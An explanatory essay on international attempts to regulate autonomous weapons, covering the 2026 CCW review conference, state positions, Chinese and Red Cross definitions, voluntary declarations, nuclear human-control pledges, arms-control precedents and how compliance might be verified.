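In November 2013 the members agreed to hold informal talks on autonomous weapons, and three years later they set up a group of government experts. By 2019 every member had accepted 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles did not require any member to change a weapon. When many states asked for treaty negotiations in 2021, Russia and the United States were among the members that refused.

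In 2023 the members told the experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Dutch chair then revised a draft after each round of talks. The drafts would ban autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully and require human judgement and control over the rest.

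The experts finished on 4 September 2026. The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called the result a breakthrough. Magnus Løvold, whose newsletter the advocacy group Lex International publishes, called it heavily watered down. Both descriptions are fair, because all 128 states could agree only after removing what some of them would not accept.

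### The last week of the 2026 conference

The CCW decides by consensus, so a proposal fails if any member objects. The Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, had to decide what the experts should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over two years, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

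Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute was over whether observers such as the European Union could speak. Delegates moved to informal, closed meetings to get around the objection, and the wording of the mandate weakened over the week. The table follows *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

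| Date | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol", and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
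| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

Diplomats distinguish between negotiating a protocol and elaborating an instrument by consensus, though the two sound similar in ordinary English. A mandate to negotiate a protocol means that a treaty is the expected result, whereas an "instrument" could be a list of recommendations. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no permission to accept negotiations of any kind. Under the final text, the experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. The members must also agree on that recommendation by consensus.

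The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant achievement and said that "multilateral diplomacy can still deliver concrete results", according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). In a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a step forward. That description has some merit, because the experts must now write an instrument after previously being asked only to list elements it might contain. But the instrument's legal force is as undecided as it was in 2023, and Russia or the United States can still block a binding version in 2028. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

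### How many states want a treaty

Campaigners and journalists give several totals for the number of states in favour of rules, and each total measures something different.

| States | What they did |
|---|---|
| 163 | Voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |
| 130 | Expressed general support for a binding instrument at some time |
| 98 | Supported a binding instrument, or were open to negotiating one, during the November conference |
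| 76 | Accepted the experts' draft, in versions from before the final cuts, as a basis for negotiations |

The total of 98 comes from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is stronger than the description in Jurist, which includes states that were only open to negotiating. Being open to talks does not commit a state to ratifying the result. The 163 votes are even weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because "an instrument" need not be binding.

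The same committee has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, with 164, 161, 156 and 163 votes in favour. The totals have changed little, but some important votes have changed. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and against in 2025 and 2026, while India voted against in 2023 but not in 2026. Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel cast the other votes against in 2026.

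General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but the vote in New York shows how much the consensus rule in Geneva matters. The resolution passed by 163 to 5, although any one of the four opponents that belong to the CCW could have blocked the same proposal in Geneva. Defenders of consensus argue that rules are of little use if the main military powers reject them. That is a reason to want those powers to join a protocol, but not necessarily to let them prevent others from writing one, since a state can decline to ratify it.

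### American and Russian objections

The United States prefers voluntary norms. At the November conference it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). In earlier CCW papers, American diplomats argued that autonomy can reduce civilian harm by making weapons more precise, and that a premature ban could prevent this. But in 2023 the United States and several allies submitted draft articles that would rule out autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can control.

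Ukraine's experience supports the American claim that guidance software can make a drone hit its target more often, but not the claim that software chooses lawful targets better than people do. Voluntary norms are also quicker to agree on and easier to revise than a treaty, but a government can drop them as soon as they become inconvenient.

Russia holds that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Existing law does prohibit deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon, but its general duties do not specify how long a drone may search for a target or how much an operator must know about the area. For much the same reason, states wrote special rules for mines even though indiscriminate attacks were already unlawful.

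According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument". The dispute was therefore more complicated than Russia and the United States against everyone else, though Russia did most of the blocking.

### Chinese and Red Cross proposals

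China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. Its position paper that year gave such weapons five characteristics:

- they carry enough force to kill;
- no person intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop them once they start;
- they kill regardless of conditions and targets;
- they learn by themselves and can develop beyond what people expect.

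China later distinguished "unacceptable" weapons, which have these five characteristics, from acceptable ones. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already illegal, and adding a simple off switch would exempt a weapon. China could therefore support such a ban and still build every drone it has shown in public.

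In 2021 the Red Cross made a broader proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and those that target people. It would allow others only with limits on their targets, area, duration and number of attacks, only where no civilians are present, and only if a person can supervise them and step in. The table shows how both proposals would apply to systems like those used in recent wars, taking China's five characteristics together.

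| System | China's definition | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun firing automatically at incoming missiles | Allowed | Allowed with supervision |
| Drone that searches for enemy radars | Allowed | Allowed within limits on area and time |
| Drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself | Allowed if it does not learn in flight | Prohibited |
| Drone that searches for any target over a city after losing its link | Allowed if it does not learn in flight | Prohibited where civilians are present |
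| Software that recommends targets to officers | Not covered | Not covered |

"Allowed" here means only that the proposal adds no ban, since the general law of war would still apply. Under the Red Cross proposal, armies would give up real military advantages. They could not send autonomous drones against infantry, even in a trench line with no civilians for miles, and requiring that a person be able to step in would help an enemy with good jammers. Terminal guidance would mostly remain legal, because an operator has already chosen the target.

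The last row shows a serious gap in both proposals. Neither would cover Lavender or Maven, so a treaty on autonomous weapons alone would not have applied to the strike on the school in Minab. In 2024 the General Assembly passed a separate resolution on military AI in general, including decision support, but it mainly asked governments to exchange views.

### Voluntary declarations and summits

The most detailed voluntary text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states agreed to review the legality of new systems, test them throughout their service life, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses and train staff to avoid automation bias. These measures apply to decision-support software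 as well as to weapons.

The declaration has no inspectors or penalties, and although the United States wrote it, it did not prevent the failures behind the Minab strike. Still, its text gives legislators and allies a specific standard to hold a government to.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on military AI in 2023. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's general call for responsible use. China declined to endorse the more detailed document at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present backed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Support from the two largest military powers has fallen as the texts have become more specific, although a change of American government also contributed.

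### Nuclear pledges and the Trump–Xi talks

Governments have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that wording.

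The 2022 wording is stronger because it also covers the information a leader relies on. In the 1983 Soviet false alarm, a person made the decision, but software produced the warning. Under the Biden–Xi wording, a state could use AI to report an incoming attack and leave its president three minutes to respond, as long as the president gave the order.

These pledges are political statements, and outsiders cannot check the computers involved. States have also been reluctant to repeat them in wider agreements. The first version of the American political declaration, in February 2023, included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version that November did not. In late 2025 more than 110 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

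Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, but this time the evidence comes mostly from what each side said afterwards. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reports that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

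If Bessent's account is accurate, the two leaders extended the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to all military decisions. But "involved" could mean approving each target or just launching a drone that chooses its own targets. Without a written text, neither country could show that the other had broken the agreement, or even that the two had meant the same thing.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

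Supporters of a treaty often cite the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before any army had used such weapons widely. The United States was then developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese company was offering another for sale. The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It does not ban making or owning them, has no inspectors, and allows lasers that blind someone by accident when used for another purpose, such as measuring distance. China, Russia and the United States have all joined the protocol, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since.

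The ban on blinding lasers was unusually easy to accept. Armies could keep their useful lasers and lost only a weapon that maimed soldiers without giving much advantage in battle. Guided drones are far more useful than blinding lasers, as the war in Ukraine has shown. A narrow ban, such as one on autonomous weapons that target individual people, would resemble the laser ban more closely than a ban on all autonomous weapons would.

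States that want to limit AI weapons could get around a veto by negotiating outside the CCW, as states did with landmines. In May 1996 CCW members could agree only to restrict anti-personnel mines, so in October Canada invited willing states to write a complete ban elsewhere. They adopted the treaty in September 1997, and 122 states signed it that December. More than 160 eventually joined, and they have destroyed tens of millions of mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, although the United States largely stopped using these mines for many years.

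The treaty has proved weaker where members feel threatened. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five of the six NATO members that border Russia left the treaty. An AI weapons treaty written outside the CCW could face the same problem sooner, because the states most likely to use the weapons would probably not join, and their neighbours might want to stay free to use them too.

If the talks stall again in 2028, the General Assembly could adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted the same text by majority vote within a week. The Express Tribune reports that some observers and former military officials already want states to consider leaving the CCW process. Such a treaty would not bind Russia or the United States, but it could still affect countries outside it by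 making their allies reluctant to supply parts or join certain operations.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors verified Cold War missile treaties by counting large objects and watching factories. Software has no physical form, and an army can copy it in seconds or replace it after the inspectors leave. A government that let foreigners study its targeting code would also show them how to fool its weapons. Even with full access, inspectors could not list everything a neural network might attack.

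Hashing solves a small part of this problem. A hash function turns a program into a short string of characters, and changing even one instruction produces a different string. A state could give inspectors the string for its approved software without revealing the code. If they later recovered a drone, they could check whether it was running the approved version. The check would not show what the program does, and it would fail if the drone's memory had burned or the owner had encrypted it.

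In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann proposed applying a similar method to records of attacks. An army would store the video, data and operator's commands from each strike and send inspectors only a hash of the record. Inspectors could later request the record and check it against the hash, which would no longer match if the army had altered the record. If an army carried out 10,000 strikes and a machine chose the target without permission in 1% of them, inspectors who examined 300 random records would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those strikes.

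That result depends on the army recording every strike honestly. The army could leave out illegal strikes or fake an operator's command before creating the hash. To check for missing records, inspectors would need an independent list of strikes, compiled from satellite images and wreckage. Such a system might work for a few hundred cruise missiles, but probably not for thousands of cheap drones a week.

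Limits on use would need less intrusive checks than limits on possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using chemical weapons but not possessing them. The main European armies did not use them against one another on the battlefield in the Second World War, though fear of retaliation probably mattered as much as the law. A similar rule could forbid drones from searching for targets over towns, or from attacking people without an operator's decision. Evidence of a violation would include the location of the attack, the victims and the drone's wreckage. Ukrainian investigators have recovered a Russian drone with readable target-recognition code.

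Investigators would usually find such evidence only after people had died, and it might not show whether a person had chosen the target. A limit on use would also let every army keep the software, so it would do little to reassure a rival that fears a sudden change of orders. States could give a standing team the right to examine crash sites, as the chemical weapons treaty does for alleged attacks, but a government at war could still keep the team out.
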